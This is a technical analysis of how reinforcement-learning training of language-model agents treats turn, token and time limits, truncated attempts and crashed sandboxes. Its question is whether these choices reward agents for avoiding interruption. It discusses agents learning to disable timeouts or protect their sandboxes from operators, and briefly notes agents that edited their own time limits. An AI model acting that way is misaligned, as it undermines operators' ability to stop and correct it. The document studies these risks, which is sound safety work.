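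The safety proofs cover interruptions that replace an agent's action, but a crash or a turn limit leaves the model's text unchanged and stops anything further from happening, so the learning algorithm treats it as part of the environment. The policy gradient then moves the model toward higher average reward with interruptions included, as the evolution strategy does in Langlois and Everitt's experiments, though in smaller steps. Switching to Q-learning would not help, because it also learns from what the environment does. Langlois and Everitt make this point about the whisky, which Q-learning would avoid if its effects counted as part of the environment.

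The proofs also require an agent to try every action in every state, which a language model never comes close to doing. A turn limit known in advance is what Orseau and Armstrong call a scheduled interruption. They want an agent to prepare for scheduled interruptions so that its work is damaged less, and suggest that this may need a completely different solution.

Orseau and Armstrong's proofs do not rule out that policy-gradient training produces agents that avoid interruption, but this does not mean that it must. A developer can still remove the incentive by ensuring that the agent loses no reward when it is interrupted, either by bootstrapping, as Pardo and colleagues do for time limits, or by resuming the attempt from a saved state.

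Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave language models a text version of the same grid without explaining the goal or the symbols. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored about 41 on the hidden safety measure, close to the maximum, as a model that accepted interruption would. But its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption cell, marked with the letter I, for an item to collect. After the cell froze it, its reasoning concluded that it must have picked the item up. Two smaller models from OpenAI did poorly on both the task and the safety measure, so their results give little evidence of how they respond to interruption. Çağatan and Zhao also trained models by reinforcement learning, but on other grids, so their work has no language-model counterpart to the A2C result.

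### The agent has to try avoidance first

Training can reinforce an action only after the agent has tried it, and the average reinforcement is proportional to how often the agent takes that action. An action that appears in one attempt in 10,000 therefore initially receives a thousandth as much reinforcement as an equally useful action that appears in one attempt in ten.

Chang and colleagues ran 3,072 attempts per step in one training stage. Over 100 such steps, an action that avoids interruption would have a 26% chance of appearing at least once if its probability were one in a million per attempt, and would appear about 31 times if its probability were one in 10,000. A successful attempt that used the action could then receive a large advantage. If one attempt in a group of eight removes the 1% hazard and succeeds, while the other seven follow the 80-step plan unprotected, the protected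 attempt's advantage averages about +0.48.

In Leike and colleagues' grid, an agent has only four possible moves and can find the button by chance. Random typing in a shell would almost never produce a command that disables a timeout, but a language model may well have read how to write one. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) says such prior knowledge may be key to efficient exploration, but that it is unclear whether current training methods lead models to discover truly new behavior.

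Çağatan and Zhao's training experiments suggest that agents can fail to discover some strategies even in simple environments. Models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters settled on the first strategies that earned reward and did not find the safer ones. Neither prompts that encouraged exploration nor an adjustment that rewards more varied behavior fixed this. The same tendency could keep an agent from learning to avoid interruption, unless its first successful strategy already does so.

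Some ways of avoiding interruption are much easier for an agent to find than others. Every batch contains some attempts that are shorter than others, so training can reinforce speed from the first update. Training can reinforce disabling a timeout only after the model tries it, and developers can estimate how often that happens by searching the records of past attempts.

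## Limits on steps, tokens and time

Nearly every agent in training works under some limit. A model can read only a fixed amount of text at once, so tokens are limited even when the developer sets no limit on turns or time. Most developers add other limits, because a stuck agent would otherwise occupy its sandbox indefinitely while the rest of the system waited.

### The limits developers set

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026, *MACO-RL*) train one 27-billion-parameter model on four kinds of work: fixing bugs, operating a Linux terminal, building software features, and assistant tasks such as managing email and calendars. Tang, Tao and colleagues (2026, *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model*) train a smaller coding agent and adapt its harness at the same time. Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026, *Correctness vs Efficiency*) train models on competitive programming, in one setting as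 agents with a terminal. Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026, *Data Recipes for Agentic Models*) report on OpenThoughts-Agent, an open project whose agents have no turn cap and usually reach a time limit instead.

| Training run | Turns | Tokens | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, coding and terminal tasks | 150 | 98,304 after the prompt | 3,600 s per attempt, 300 s per tool call |
| Zhang and colleagues, assistant tasks | 50 | 65,536 after the prompt | 3,600 s per attempt, 300 s per tool call |
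| Tang and colleagues | 60 | 65,536 | No overall limit stated |
| Zheng and colleagues, agentic setting | 72 | 61,440 | 120 s per sandbox session |
| Raoof and colleagues | No cap | 32,768 | 1,800 s per attempt |

The figures for Zhang and colleagues come from the second stage of their training. In the first stage, the token limit was 131,072, and assistant tasks began with 150 steps.

Memory is limited too. Raoof and colleagues give each sandbox about 2 gigabytes, and Zheng and colleagues give those in their agentic setting between 1 and 8 gigabytes.

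Limits are often tighter in training than in testing. Tang and colleagues raise theirs to 150 turns and 131,072 tokens when they evaluate the finished agent. They explain that training requires several attempts at every task, so they keep attempts short to limit the cost. Evaluation requires only one attempt per task, which leaves room for the agent to read, check and submit. They also cite evidence that shorter attempts make reinforcement learning more stable. When testing on one standard set of bug-fixing tasks, Zhang and colleagues allow 300 steps and two hours, twice what they allow in training. Agents in these projects therefore reach limits more often in training than in testing.

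### How often agents reach them

Raoof and colleagues report the clearest figures, from two training runs of the same 8-billion-parameter model that differed only in the source of the tasks. About 80% of attempts were timing out by the end of the run on short programming problems, while the rate stayed between 18% and 36% throughout the run on tasks modeled on freelance work.

The 80% rate is far above those for SWE-Master (about 20% early in training) and the KAT-Coder audit (6–7%), but the figures don't form a trend because the limits differ. An 8-billion-parameter model with half an hour and no turn cap is also not closely comparable to a stronger model with an hour.

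Zhang, Tang and Zheng and their colleagues report their limits but not how often attempts reached them. Under ordinary training with the basic harness, Tang and colleagues' agent took an average of 52 turns with a cap of 60, so at most about a quarter of attempts can have finished within 30 turns. Many probably reached the cap, but the average doesn't show how many. The same attempts used only about 32,000 tokens on average, half the token limit, so the turn limit was the tighter one. In a related run by Tang and colleagues, where the agent also received written guidance, only 3 of 8,464 training attempts ran out of clock time.

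Tokens seem to matter more in Zhang and colleagues' work. The table compares average use in the first 20 training steps of one run with average use around step 190.

| Task | Turns, early → late | Turn limit | Tokens, early → late | Token limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 7 → 8 | 50 | 32,600 → 36,200 | 65,536 |
| Terminal | 15 → 16 | 150 | 28,400 → 36,500 | 98,304 |
| Bug fixing | 47 → 62 | 150 | 54,800 → 74,900 | 98,304 |
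| Feature building | 77 → 111 | 150 | 84,900 → 80,600 | 98,304 |

The token figures appear to include tool output as well as the model's own text. If the limit counts the same tokens, the average feature-building attempt used more than 80% of it, and many attempts must have come close to running out. Terminal tasks stayed well below the limits on both measures. A single truncation rate for the whole run would not show this difference.

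Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) set an even tighter limit in *SWE-MiniSandbox*. They allowed coding agents 300 seconds per attempt, and the average attempt lasted between 228 and 277 seconds, depending on the model and the type of sandbox.

Their paper also counts command timeouts, each of which comes after a 60-second wait. Agents averaged between 0.83 and 0.93 timeouts per task in ordinary containers, and between 0.31 and 0.39 in the lighter sandbox that Yuan and colleagues built. In one comparison that started from the same model in both systems, timeouts fell from 0.83 to 0.34 per task. This cut the waiting time per attempt from about 50 seconds to about 20, out of a 300-second budget. The number of timeouts therefore depends on the system that runs the agent's commands as well as on the commands themselves.

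### Masking an unfinished attempt

The practice of masking attempts that run out of budget goes back to DAPO, a 2025 training recipe tested on mathematics problems. The model wrote one long answer to each problem without using tools. DAPO's developers argued that scoring a cut-off answer as wrong could confuse the model about which reasoning was valid. When they masked such answers, which they called overlong filtering, the model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 30% to 36%.

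They then added a length penalty that starts at 16,384 tokens and grows steadily to −1 at 20,480, so an answer of 18,432 tokens loses half a point. The reward therefore falls gradually before the limit instead of dropping suddenly.

DeepSWE, a coding agent released in July 2025, extended the idea to work over many turns. Its developers mask any attempt that reaches the context limit, the step limit or the time limit, and call this compact filtering. Their reason, which differs from DAPO's, was to avoid rewarding undeserved success. An agent may stumble on a correct repair early, fail to notice, and spend its remaining turns doing nothing useful. If the tests then pass and the attempt earns full reward, training reinforces the useless turns along with the good ones. The developers found that this could eventually make training collapse. They also hoped that rewarding only deliberate submissions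 would encourage the agent to test its work until it was confident enough to submit. The ROLL team at Alibaba also adopted a selective form of masking in 2026.

Tang and colleagues count an attempt as usable for training only if it finished within its limits and its group still contains both a success and a failure after they remove unfinished attempts. They cite DAPO and DeepSWE for this rule. Suppose three of four attempts pass and the fourth runs out of turns. If the fourth scored zero, each success would have an advantage of +0.25 and the unfinished attempt would have one of −0.75. Under Tang and colleagues' rule, removing the unfinished attempt leaves only successes, so none of the group is usable for training.

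Although masking keeps unfinished attempts out of the model's update, limits still influence the agent through the choice of harness, which includes its tools and the automatic messages it receives. A second AI model proposes changes to the harness, and Tang and colleagues accept a change only if neither the pass rate nor the share of usable attempts falls. They rejected one proposal that raised the pass rate by 2.7% because it cut the usable share by 7.0% (both figures are relative to the existing harness). This rule favors a harness that helps the agent finish.

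### Zero or partial credit

OpenThoughts-Agent is stricter. Raoof and colleagues give zero reward to attempts that time out, run out of memory or produce output the harness cannot parse, and they keep those attempts in the update. They mask only attempts that fail because of temporary faults in the sandbox service or the network. They do not justify this rule in detail, but it roughly separates failures the agent could have prevented from those it could not.

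The separation is only rough, because a slow model server can also use up an agent's half hour. Du and colleagues, by contrast, mask clock timeouts.

Zhang and colleagues use two rules within one training run for attempts that exceed their budget. Attempts at assistant tasks score zero, because these tasks rarely need long interaction and an overrun may indicate repeated calls or invalid output. Assistant attempts average about 8 steps, so one that reaches 50 has probably gone wrong. For coding and terminal tasks, the system runs the verifier on whatever the agent has produced and gives 80% of the resulting reward.

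| How the attempt ended | Coding and terminal tasks | Assistant tasks | Kept in the update? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normally | Full reward | Full reward | Yes |
| Out of time, steps or context | 80% of the earned reward | 0 | Yes |
| Infrastructure failure | 0 | 0 | No |

The 80% rule acts differently on easy and hard tasks. Zhang and colleagues compare each of a group's eight attempts with the mean of the other seven. Consider an attempt that ran out of budget but left behind a repair that passes the tests:

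| Other attempts that pass | Advantage if it had finished | Advantage with 80% credit | Advantage if scored zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 7 | +0.57 | +0.37 | −0.43 |
| 5 of 7 | +0.29 | +0.09 | −0.71 |
| 6 of 7 | +0.14 | −0.06 | −0.86 |
| 7 of 7 | 0 | −0.20 | −1.00 |

Training still reinforces a slow success when fewer than 80% of the other attempts succeed, and discourages it when more do. On hard tasks, the agent can therefore learn from a repair it never submitted, while on easy ones it learns to finish sooner. Zhang and colleagues' system favors tasks that the model has recently solved about a quarter of the time, so training should reinforce slow successes in most groups. If the unsubmitted repair fails the tests, the attempt scores zero under this rule too.

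By DeepSWE's reasoning, the 80% rule is flawed because it rewards whatever the agent did after finding the repair. This objection has some merit, but masking discards correct work, such as the finished but unsubmitted repairs in SWE-Master. SWE-Master gives those repairs half credit, which is a similar compromise.

### A deadline that depends on the other attempts

In Zhang and colleagues' coding and terminal tasks, the system ends any attempt that has been running for 2,400 seconds once at least 80% of its group has finished. The rule is meant to save time, because the eight attempts at a task share a slot that can't take on a new task until all of them are done.

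Since 80% of eight is 6.4, seven attempts have to finish before the rule applies. It can therefore cut off only the last attempt in a group. If all eight start together and the seventh finishes after $t_7$ seconds, the deadline for the last one is

$$D = \min\big(3600,\ \max(2400,\ t_7)\big).$$

If the other seven attempts finish within 1,200 seconds, the last one can run until 2,400 seconds. If the seventh finishes at 3,000 seconds, the system ends the eighth immediately. If two attempts are still running, both can continue to the ordinary limit of 3,600 seconds unless one finishes first. The model in each attempt cannot tell that the other attempt exists.

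Zhang and colleagues do not report how often the rule takes effect. It can end at most one attempt in eight, and probably ends far fewer. Attempts in Du and colleagues' separate system averaged about 15 minutes, so few would have reached a 40-minute cutoff.

They also don't specify how they score a straggler. If it counts as an ordinary timeout, it receives 80% of its earned reward. In a group where all eight repairs pass, the last attempt then has an advantage of −0.20 and each of the others has one of about +0.03. The cutoff creates the only difference in reward within the group, so the update only trains the model to avoid whatever made the last attempt slower than the others.

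The agent cannot see the deadline or affect how fast the other attempts go, but it can lower its own risk by finishing within 40 minutes. The rule makes the deadline partly random, but it still creates the usual pressure to work faster. The system also interrupts attempts in a different way, by discarding any that are still running when it sends out new model weights.

### What a limit can teach

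Raoof and colleagues' two runs show that an agent trained under a limit may not learn to finish sooner. Timeouts scored zero in both. In the run on freelance-style tasks, the agent took 11% fewer turns and made 8% fewer tool calls on held-out tasks than before training, and its training reward rose from about 0.54 to 0.73. In the run on programming problems, the agent took 32% more turns and made 31% more tool calls. Its training reward rose from 0.47 to 0.51, then collapsed to 0.14 as timeouts became more common.

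Among attempts that finished without an error, the average reward fell only from 0.65 to 0.54, so timeouts seem to account for much of the collapse. Raoof and colleagues think the agent earned more reward on the programming problems by thinking longer and trying more fixes, until it tried so many that it ran out of time. The longer attempts also improved its work up to a point, since a version saved before the end of training solved 18 more tasks in a set of 100 than the starting model, and failed only one that the starting model had solved. Timeouts were penalized throughout training, but the benefit of working longer evidently outweighed the penalty for most of the run.

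Once timeouts are that common, the penalty becomes less effective. If 80% of attempts time out independently, about one in six groups of eight attempts consists entirely of timeouts and provides no training signal.

An agent trained under a limit may also learn to skip useful work. Tang and colleagues found that, under ordinary training, their agent ran tests 2.87 times per attempt at the start of the first pass through the tasks and 1.58 times at the start of the second. With an improved harness that included testing tools and reminders about the remaining budget, the drop was larger, from 2.83 to 1.21. Tang and colleagues caution that these figures do not establish a cause. One possible explanation is that attempts with a lot of testing were more likely to run out of turns and so drop out of training. But successful attempts were also much shorter than failed ones, which could favor brevity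 even without a limit.

Better evidence comes from limits on the running time of the programs that an agent writes. Zheng and colleagues trained separate copies of a model on the same tasks, each with a test suite of different strictness. The loosest suite used only small inputs, which even a slow program can handle. The strictest included inputs large enough to make a slow program exceed its time or memory limit.

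With strict tests, fewer programs exceeded their limits. On hard problems, however, more programs gave wrong answers, and the overall share of solved problems hardly changed. The same trade-off appeared whether the model answered directly, used a Python tool or worked as an agent in a terminal. Training can teach a model to avoid hitting a time limit when the reward requires it, and in this case the model did so legitimately, by writing faster programs.

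Limits also affect whether an agent submits partial work. Suppose an agent is on its last turn with a repair that has probability $q$ of passing, and the average score for the task is $b$. The table shows how strongly training is expected to encourage or discourage each choice.

| Treatment of unfinished attempts | Submit now | Run out of turns |
|---|---|---|
| Scored zero | $q-b$ | $-b$ |
| 80% of the earned reward | $q-b$ | $0.8q-b$ |
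| Masked | $q-b$ | 0 |

If unfinished attempts score zero, submitting any repair is at least as good as running out of turns. With 80% credit, submitting is still better, but by a smaller margin. With masking, running out can be better. If a repair has a 20% chance of success and the average score is 0.375, submitting it has an expected advantage of −0.175, while running out has no effect on training. Training then discourages the agent from submitting doubtful work but not from using up its turns. DeepSWE's developers may have wanted this, since they hoped for more confident submissions, but it could also help explain why unfinished answers became more common under full masking in Zhou and colleagues' experiments.

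Developers sometimes end attempts early to correct a specific fault. In Zhang and colleagues' first training stage, the assistant began to write malformed tool calls, which the harness rejected, and the AI model grading its work was too lenient about them. One attempt received full reward even though the harness had rejected 90 calls in 144 turns. Two training steps later, every assistant attempt in the batch contained rejected calls.

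Zhang and colleagues first went back to an earlier version of the model and deducted 0.1 for each malformed call. When the problem returned, they cut the limits from 150 steps to 50 and from 131,072 tokens to 65,536. When it returned again, they ended each attempt at its first malformed call with a reward of zero, and training stayed stable for the remaining 100 steps. Interrupting the agent at the mistake apparently solved the problem after tighter general limits had failed, although the earlier penalties were still in place. The agent could avoid this interruption by writing its calls correctly.

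### Whether the agent knows its budget or can change it

Some agents receive a countdown, as in SWE-Master. Tang and colleagues' agent gets a reminder when it has 30, 12 and 5 turns left, or when its remaining context falls to about 24,600, 12,300 and 6,100 tokens. The reminders include instructions to narrow its investigation and leave room to check, prepare and submit the repair. A submission on the last turn counts as finished, so an agent that follows them can avoid truncation.

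Tang and colleagues tested the reminders as part of a bundle that also included a tool for preparing the repair and warnings about repeated actions. The bundle raised the pass rate by 5.6% and the share of usable attempts by 7.4%, relative to the harness without it. They made only 184 attempts with each version of the harness and did not test the reminders separately. They later reworded the reminders to encourage the agent to run a few relevant tests rather than every test in the repository, and both rates rose again, by 3.5% and 3.9%.

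Other agents may have to work out the limits from experience. The condensed prompts that Zhang and colleagues publish include instructions for calling tools and ending a session, but don't list any cap on steps, tokens or total time. An agent trained without being told its limits can still become faster, because training favors quick attempts, but it can't adjust its pace to the time it has left.

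How much an agent can control when it reaches a limit depends on what the limit counts. The number of turns depends almost entirely on what the agent does. So does the number of tokens, except that a command may print far more than the agent expected. Clock time also includes delays in the model server and the sandbox, which the agent can do little about.

Agents are allowed to set some smaller limits themselves. In Zhang and colleagues' terminal tasks, the agent specifies how many seconds to wait after each command. In Tang and colleagues' testing tool, the agent can choose a timeout of up to 45 seconds. Neither setting extends the whole attempt, and a longer wait uses up more of any overall time limit.

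The harness or the training program normally enforces the overall cap from outside the sandbox, so the agent cannot change it with ordinary commands. Even the AI model that rewrote Tang and colleagues' harness changed only the tools and messages, and every version of the agent had the same 60 turns. Agents have edited their own time limits in other cases, where they had access to them.

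## Crashed rollouts: discarded or scored as failures

Unlike turn limits, which developers set on purpose, crashes are accidental. Containers fail to start, disks fill up, and the servers that run the model go down mid-attempt. Whether the agent then loses reward depends largely on whether the training system detects the fault.

### How often attempts fail

Three training reports from 2026 give figures. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* compares a coding agent's sandboxes before and after repairs. Du and colleagues trained one model separately under three existing harnesses (Claude Code, OpenHands and OpenCode). *Nemotron 3 Ultra* breaks down the software failures NVIDIA saw while training a 550-billion-parameter model.

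| Source | Event | Share of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* | At least one sandbox fault | Attempts in an audit of early training | About 16%, later below 2% |
| *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* | Timeout that invalidated the attempt | All attempts | 6–7%, later below 1% |
| *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* | Corrupted verifier output | Samples | 6–7%, later below 1% |
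| Du and colleagues, Claude Code | Exclusion from the update | All attempts | 7.1% |
| Du and colleagues, OpenHands | Exclusion from the update | All attempts | 2.4% |
| Du and colleagues, OpenCode | Exclusion from the update | All attempts | 6.4% |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | Sandbox or tool fault | Software failures | 36% |

Each of Du and colleagues' runs had 126 steps of 512 attempts, or about 64,500 attempts, so they excluded roughly 1,500 under OpenHands and 4,600 under Claude Code. All three runs used the same model, tasks and sandbox system, but the main causes of exclusion differed. Most exclusions were wall-clock timeouts under Claude Code and environment setup failures under OpenCode. These two harnesses had similar totals, but an agent could learn different things from their failures. A setup failure is exogenous because it happens before the agent has done anything, while a timeout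 depends partly on how the agent spends its time. Du and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so temporary problems on the cluster could also explain part of the gap between harnesses.

A low rate per attempt can still affect many groups. If the exclusions were spread evenly, about 45% of groups of eight attempts would contain at least one excluded attempt under Claude Code, and about 18% would under OpenHands. At the KAT-Coder audit's original rate of 16%, three quarters of such groups would contain a faulty attempt. Faults tend to cluster on particular tasks and machines, so the real shares are probably lower.

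NVIDIA's 36% is not comparable with the other figures because it is the share of software failures that involved sandboxes or tool calls, and it doesn't show how often attempts failed. Some of these failures may have stopped a whole training job instead of a single attempt. Another 56% of the failures came from the software that generates the model's text. The KAT-Coder audit would not have counted those because it looked for faults in the sandbox.

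### Leaving the crash out

Developers who recognize a crash usually keep it out of the update. Du and colleagues leave the crashed attempt in the batch but give it zero weight. In *ClawGym II*, Song, Bai and colleagues (2026) train a general-purpose agent through Claude Code and OpenClaw, a harness for personal-assistant work. They discard attempts that hit an explicit sandbox failure, such as a connection error or a failed start, from both the advantage calculation and the update. This has the same effect on learning as giving them zero weight.

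*GLM-5* (2026), on a model from the company Zhipu AI, describes a system that records why each attempt failed and removes those that failed because the environment collapsed. If more than half of the group is still valid, the system repeats valid attempts to refill the group. Otherwise it drops the whole group.

The table compares refilling with the treatments already worked out for the login group of three successes, four ordinary failures and one crash:

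| Treatment of the crash | Baseline | Advantage of the crash | Each success | Each ordinary failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scored zero | 3/8 | −0.375 | +0.625 | −0.375 |
| Masked or discarded | 3/7 | none | +0.571 | −0.429 |
| Replaced with a copy of a success | 4/8 | none | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Replaced with a copy of a failure | 3/8 | none | +0.625 | −0.375 |

Under the refilling rule, the copied attempt counts twice. If it is a success, training reinforces everything the agent did in it with a total weight of 1, compared with 0.5 for each of the other two successes. The rule doesn't specify which attempt to copy, although the choice matters slightly. Copying adds some noise, but it doesn't penalize the crash. If the other seven attempts all succeed, the copy is a success too, so all eight scores still tie.

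The system keeps a group of eight attempts only if at least five are valid. If crashes were independent and hit 7.1% of attempts, it would drop about one group in 700. At a 16% crash rate, it would drop about one in 37. Most dropped groups probably come from tasks with broken environments, and dropping those does no harm. But the rule could also remove tasks on which the agent itself tends to crash the sandbox, leaving the agent with little practice at them.

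A crash matters in systems without groups as well. In one of their set-ups, Song and colleagues make a single attempt at each of 256 tasks and use a critic as the baseline. The advantage at each point in the attempt is

$$\hat{A}_t = R - V(s_t),$$

where $R$ is the final reward and $V(s_t)$ is the critic's estimate of that reward from the history so far. If the agent is doing well and the critic expects 0.8, a crash that counts as zero gives the latest tokens an advantage of −0.8. The penalty is largest when the agent was closest to success. Discarding the attempt avoids this, at the cost of losing that task for the step.

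### Restoring the sandbox and carrying on

Discarding an attempt loses the computing time spent on it. *Belayer* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that continues the attempt instead. The median attempt the researchers measured lasted 461 seconds. When they made 1% of the agent's actions fail and restarted the affected attempts from the beginning, attempts took 48.7% longer.

Belayer saves the sandbox between actions. Once a command has finished, the agent can't change anything until the model has written its next message, so the system uses this pause to freeze the container and copy its files and running processes. It stores the copy with the conversation up to that point. If the container later crashes, the system builds a new one from the original image, restores the saved files and processes, and returns the model to the matching point in the conversation, where it writes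 new actions.

The restored files must match the model's context. If the system restored only the files, the context might include an edit that no longer existed. The system also can't just rerun the old commands, because some have a different effect the second time. For example, a command that adds a line to a file would add it twice.

Saving takes time, so Belayer does it only when the expected benefit is large enough. Let $p$ be the chance that the next action fails and $C$ the time needed to redo all the work since the last save. The system saves when

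$$p\,C \ge O,$$

where $O$ is the delay it expects the save to cause after subtracting the time that overlaps with the model's writing. With a 1% chance of failure and 300 seconds of unsaved work, a save is worthwhile if it would delay the agent by three seconds or less.

In the group of eight, suppose the crashed attempt resumes and then succeeds as often as the other seven did, three times in seven. If it succeeds, the baseline is 4/8 and its advantage is +0.5. If it fails, the baseline is 3/8 and its advantage is −0.375. The average is

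$$\tfrac{3}{7}(0.5) + \tfrac{4}{7}(-0.375) = 0.$$

On average, the crash therefore doesn't reduce the agent's reward, whereas scoring it as zero reduces the reward by 0.375. The agent also has no memory of the crash, because the restored conversation ends before it. As a result, an agent trained this way can learn little about avoiding such crashes.

Belayer handles failures of the model server separately. It saves the model's text every 256 tokens, and a standby program takes over when the main one fails. Without these measures, with a 32-billion-parameter model, detecting a failure took about 30 seconds, rebuilding the server took 38.5 seconds, and regenerating the lost text took tens of seconds more. None of this is visible to the agent, but the delay may still count towards its time limit. Under a limit of 300 seconds per attempt, like the one Yuan and colleagues use, detection and rebuilding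 alone would take up almost a quarter of the time.

Belayer restores only what is inside the container. If an agent had changed a remote database, the change would remain after recovery, but the restored conversation would date from before it. Zhou, Hu and colleagues avoid this problem by preventing agents from writing to anything outside the container.

### Faults that pass for the agent's mistakes

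These methods help only if the system detects the fault. Many faults leave an attempt that looks complete, with a normal ending and a reward of zero.

The KAT-Coder developers had this problem but didn't recognize it at first. Reward rose slowly and training sometimes collapsed, so they spent considerable effort adjusting the learning algorithm. The audit later showed that much of the trouble came from the sandboxes. After the repairs, training collapsed about a tenth as often. The developers fixed several faults in the same period, so it's unclear how much each one contributed.

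Zhou, Hu and colleagues tested the effect more directly by injecting faults into an existing training program at a probability of 0.5%. Because each attempt had many steps, this affected about 9% of attempts, and the model's validation scores visibly changed. Faults that only wiped out rewards at random would have made the average update about 9% smaller without changing its direction, but an error can also mislead the model. In one example, an injected out-of-memory error reached the model as ordinary command output. The model mistook it for a memory problem in the program it was repairing, changed course, and never exposed the real bug. An attempt like this ends normally and fails its tests, so the record of how it ended doesn't show the fault.

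Song and colleagues describe a similar problem. Their software read tool calls while the model was still writing them, and it sometimes cut a correctly written call short. They now wait for the whole message before reading it. In one of Du and colleagues' runs, all 1,024 attempts ended after a single turn because the software that reads tool calls was incompatible with the model. In *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe the system that runs sandboxes for the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, one unit of which runs about 3 million a day. They warn that an outage in a supporting service, such as the mirror from which agents download software packages, can make agents fail their tasks and so corrupt the reward.

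Du and colleagues measured how much a default score of zero can distort results, but only in validation, where scores do not affect the model's weights. Their system gives a validation task zero if the harness fails and does not retry it. Excluding the lost tasks changed the scores of four training runs by 0.6 to 5.2 percentage points. All four runs began from the same model, so their initial scores should have matched, but they differed by up to 2.4 points before the correction and by at most 0.8 after it. The runs had different numbers of attempts in progress at once, which may have caused different numbers of failures.

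When a repository does not build completely, Du and colleagues' system reports a setup failure instead of a zero reward, because a default zero during training would affect the weights. They also found that in about 2.5% of the tasks they inspected, the verifier applied the reference solution itself, so an agent could be rewarded regardless of its work.

The corrupted verifiers at KAT-Coder are a more serious case, because they reversed the reward. Certain system settings, which the software applied when it started a remote sandbox, overrode others that some verifiers relied on, and those verifiers then gave wrong results. Suppose a fault reverses each reward with probability $f$, whatever the agent does. If the true chance of success is $r$, the average recorded reward is

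$$(1-f)\,r + f\,(1-r) = f + (1-2f)\,r.$$

If a fraction $f = 0.065$ of rewards are reversed, the useful signal shrinks to 87% of its original size. If the same fraction of rollouts crashed and always scored zero, 93.5% would remain, so reversing rewards reduces the signal by about twice as much as losing them. Neither changes the direction of the average update.

But this fault was probably not random, since it affected some verifiers and not others. If it reversed every result on a task, $f$ would be 1 for that task, and training would reinforce failed repairs and discourage successful ones. If it turned every result into a failure, all the attempts would score the same, and comparing them would provide no training signal. The agent had finished its work in all these cases, so masking attempts based on how they ended would not have caught the fault, and the KAT-Coder developers had to find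 and repair it.

### Timeouts with more than one possible cause

Clock timeouts are the hardest events to classify, since either the agent or a slow machine can cause them. Du and colleagues exclude rollouts that time out, OpenThoughts-Agent scores them as zero, and Zhang and colleagues reduce their reward.

Storage problems caused most of the timeouts in KAT-Coder's training. At peak times, the many large container images needed for training filled about 95% of the disk space on the machines that ran the sandboxes. The machines were almost constantly deleting old files to make room, which slowed the sandboxes until attempts timed out. The developers changed the system to delete images sooner if it was unlikely to need them again. Disk use fell to about 60%, and timeouts fell from 6–7% of attempts to below 1%. If the agent's behavior stayed roughly the same, storage caused at least five in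 six of the original timeouts, and scoring those as zero would have penalized the agent for a problem it didn't cause.

Some of the timeouts that Du and colleagues report, however, probably depended on what the agent did. Their three harnesses used the same sandbox system, but timeouts were the main reason for excluding attempts only under Claude Code. The harness affects how an agent works, including which tools it has and how it manages its history. One of their published tasks gives the agent 3,000 seconds. Under OpenHands, 99% of attempts finished the agent's part of the work within about 2,800 seconds, so few would have reached a limit of that length.

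Excluding timeouts removes the penalty for being slow, which can make a model write longer answers, as experiments with masked answers have shown. Du and colleagues' agents did write more as training went on, but the increase didn't track the exclusion rate. The average attempt grew from 43,500 to 90,900 tokens under OpenHands, where they excluded the fewest attempts, but only from 41,000 to 51,000 under Claude Code, where they excluded the most. Longer attempts apparently helped in some other way, such as by allowing more checking. The share of OpenHands attempts in which the agent read back a file it had edited rose from 73.6% to 98.1%.

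Some of the extra work was useless. On 500 validation tasks, the share of attempts that used up their budget on repetition rose from 1.6% to 5.4% over the OpenHands run. Du and colleagues inferred this category from repetition in the records, so the exact figures are uncertain. Such attempts would normally have scored zero in training, but they still became more common.

When training a specialized model for software engineering, NVIDIA masks every attempt that reaches 200 turns and every attempt in which the agent or the verifier runs out of time. It explains that the final reward can wrongly penalize or reward an attempt. Masking avoids having to decide what caused a timeout and keeps the agent from being penalized for slow machines, but the agent also learns nothing from timeouts it could have prevented.

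The finished Nemotron 3 Ultra is one step further removed from these attempts, because in its last stage of training it learned to match the word choices of several specialized models, including the one for software engineering. Most of the agent tasks in that stage involved only a single turn. The training signal was the specialized models' probabilities rather than a final reward, so a crash could interrupt the work but could not turn a success into a score of zero. Any habit of avoiding interruptions would have had to come from earlier reinforcement learning or from the specialized models it imitated.

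### Crashes that the agent causes by accident

Agents sometimes crash their own sandboxes with ordinary commands. Huang and colleagues describe an agent that searched every file on its system for a piece of text. One was a special file through which Linux exposes information about memory, and reading it triggered a bug that crashed the kernel, the core of the operating system.

In a security task, an agent was supposed to attack a separate virtual machine, but the attack commands ran inside the agent's own container and crashed its kernel. Another agent ran `yes`, a standard command that prints the same line forever. DeepSeek's platform records command output so that users can retrieve it later, and the recording grew to tens of gigabytes.

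Huang and colleagues attribute these failures to ordinary commands and execution mistakes, not deliberate attempts to do damage. The agent and the system share responsibility for each one. Searching the whole disk is careless, but it should not crash a kernel. A platform could also cap the output it stores, as the newer version of Amazon's sandbox software does.

If the training system excludes such crashes, it hides a real mistake. Suppose an agent searches the whole disk in half of its attempts and only the project folder in the other half. The wide search crashes the sandbox 20% of the time. When it doesn't, the agent repairs the bug in 60% of attempts, compared with 50% after the narrow search. Counting crashes, the wide search succeeds only 48% of the time, so the narrow one is slightly better. The table shows the average push that each search receives:

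| Treatment of crashes | Whole disk | Project folder |
|---|---|---|
| Scored zero | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| Masked and left out of the mean | +0.04 | −0.04 |

Masking crashed rollouts makes training favor the wide search that can crash the sandbox, because the search is rewarded when it works and its crashes are left out. Restoring the sandbox to a point before the search has a similar effect, because the agent chooses again and the final record contains only searches that didn't crash.

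Scoring the crash as zero corrects this, but it also makes the crash behavior-contingent in the sense that matters for the safety argument, because the agent can now get more reward by keeping its sandbox running. From these examples, it would learn to search fewer files, limit output, and check where a command will run, all of which are harmless and useful. An agent can also discover a narrower search much more easily than a way to protect the sandbox from its operators.

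NVIDIA's handling of malformed tool calls suggests a compromise. It gives a negative advantage to the tokens in the faulty call. A training system could do the same for a command that crashes the sandbox and mask the rest of the attempt. The agent would learn to avoid that command without being penalized for its earlier work.

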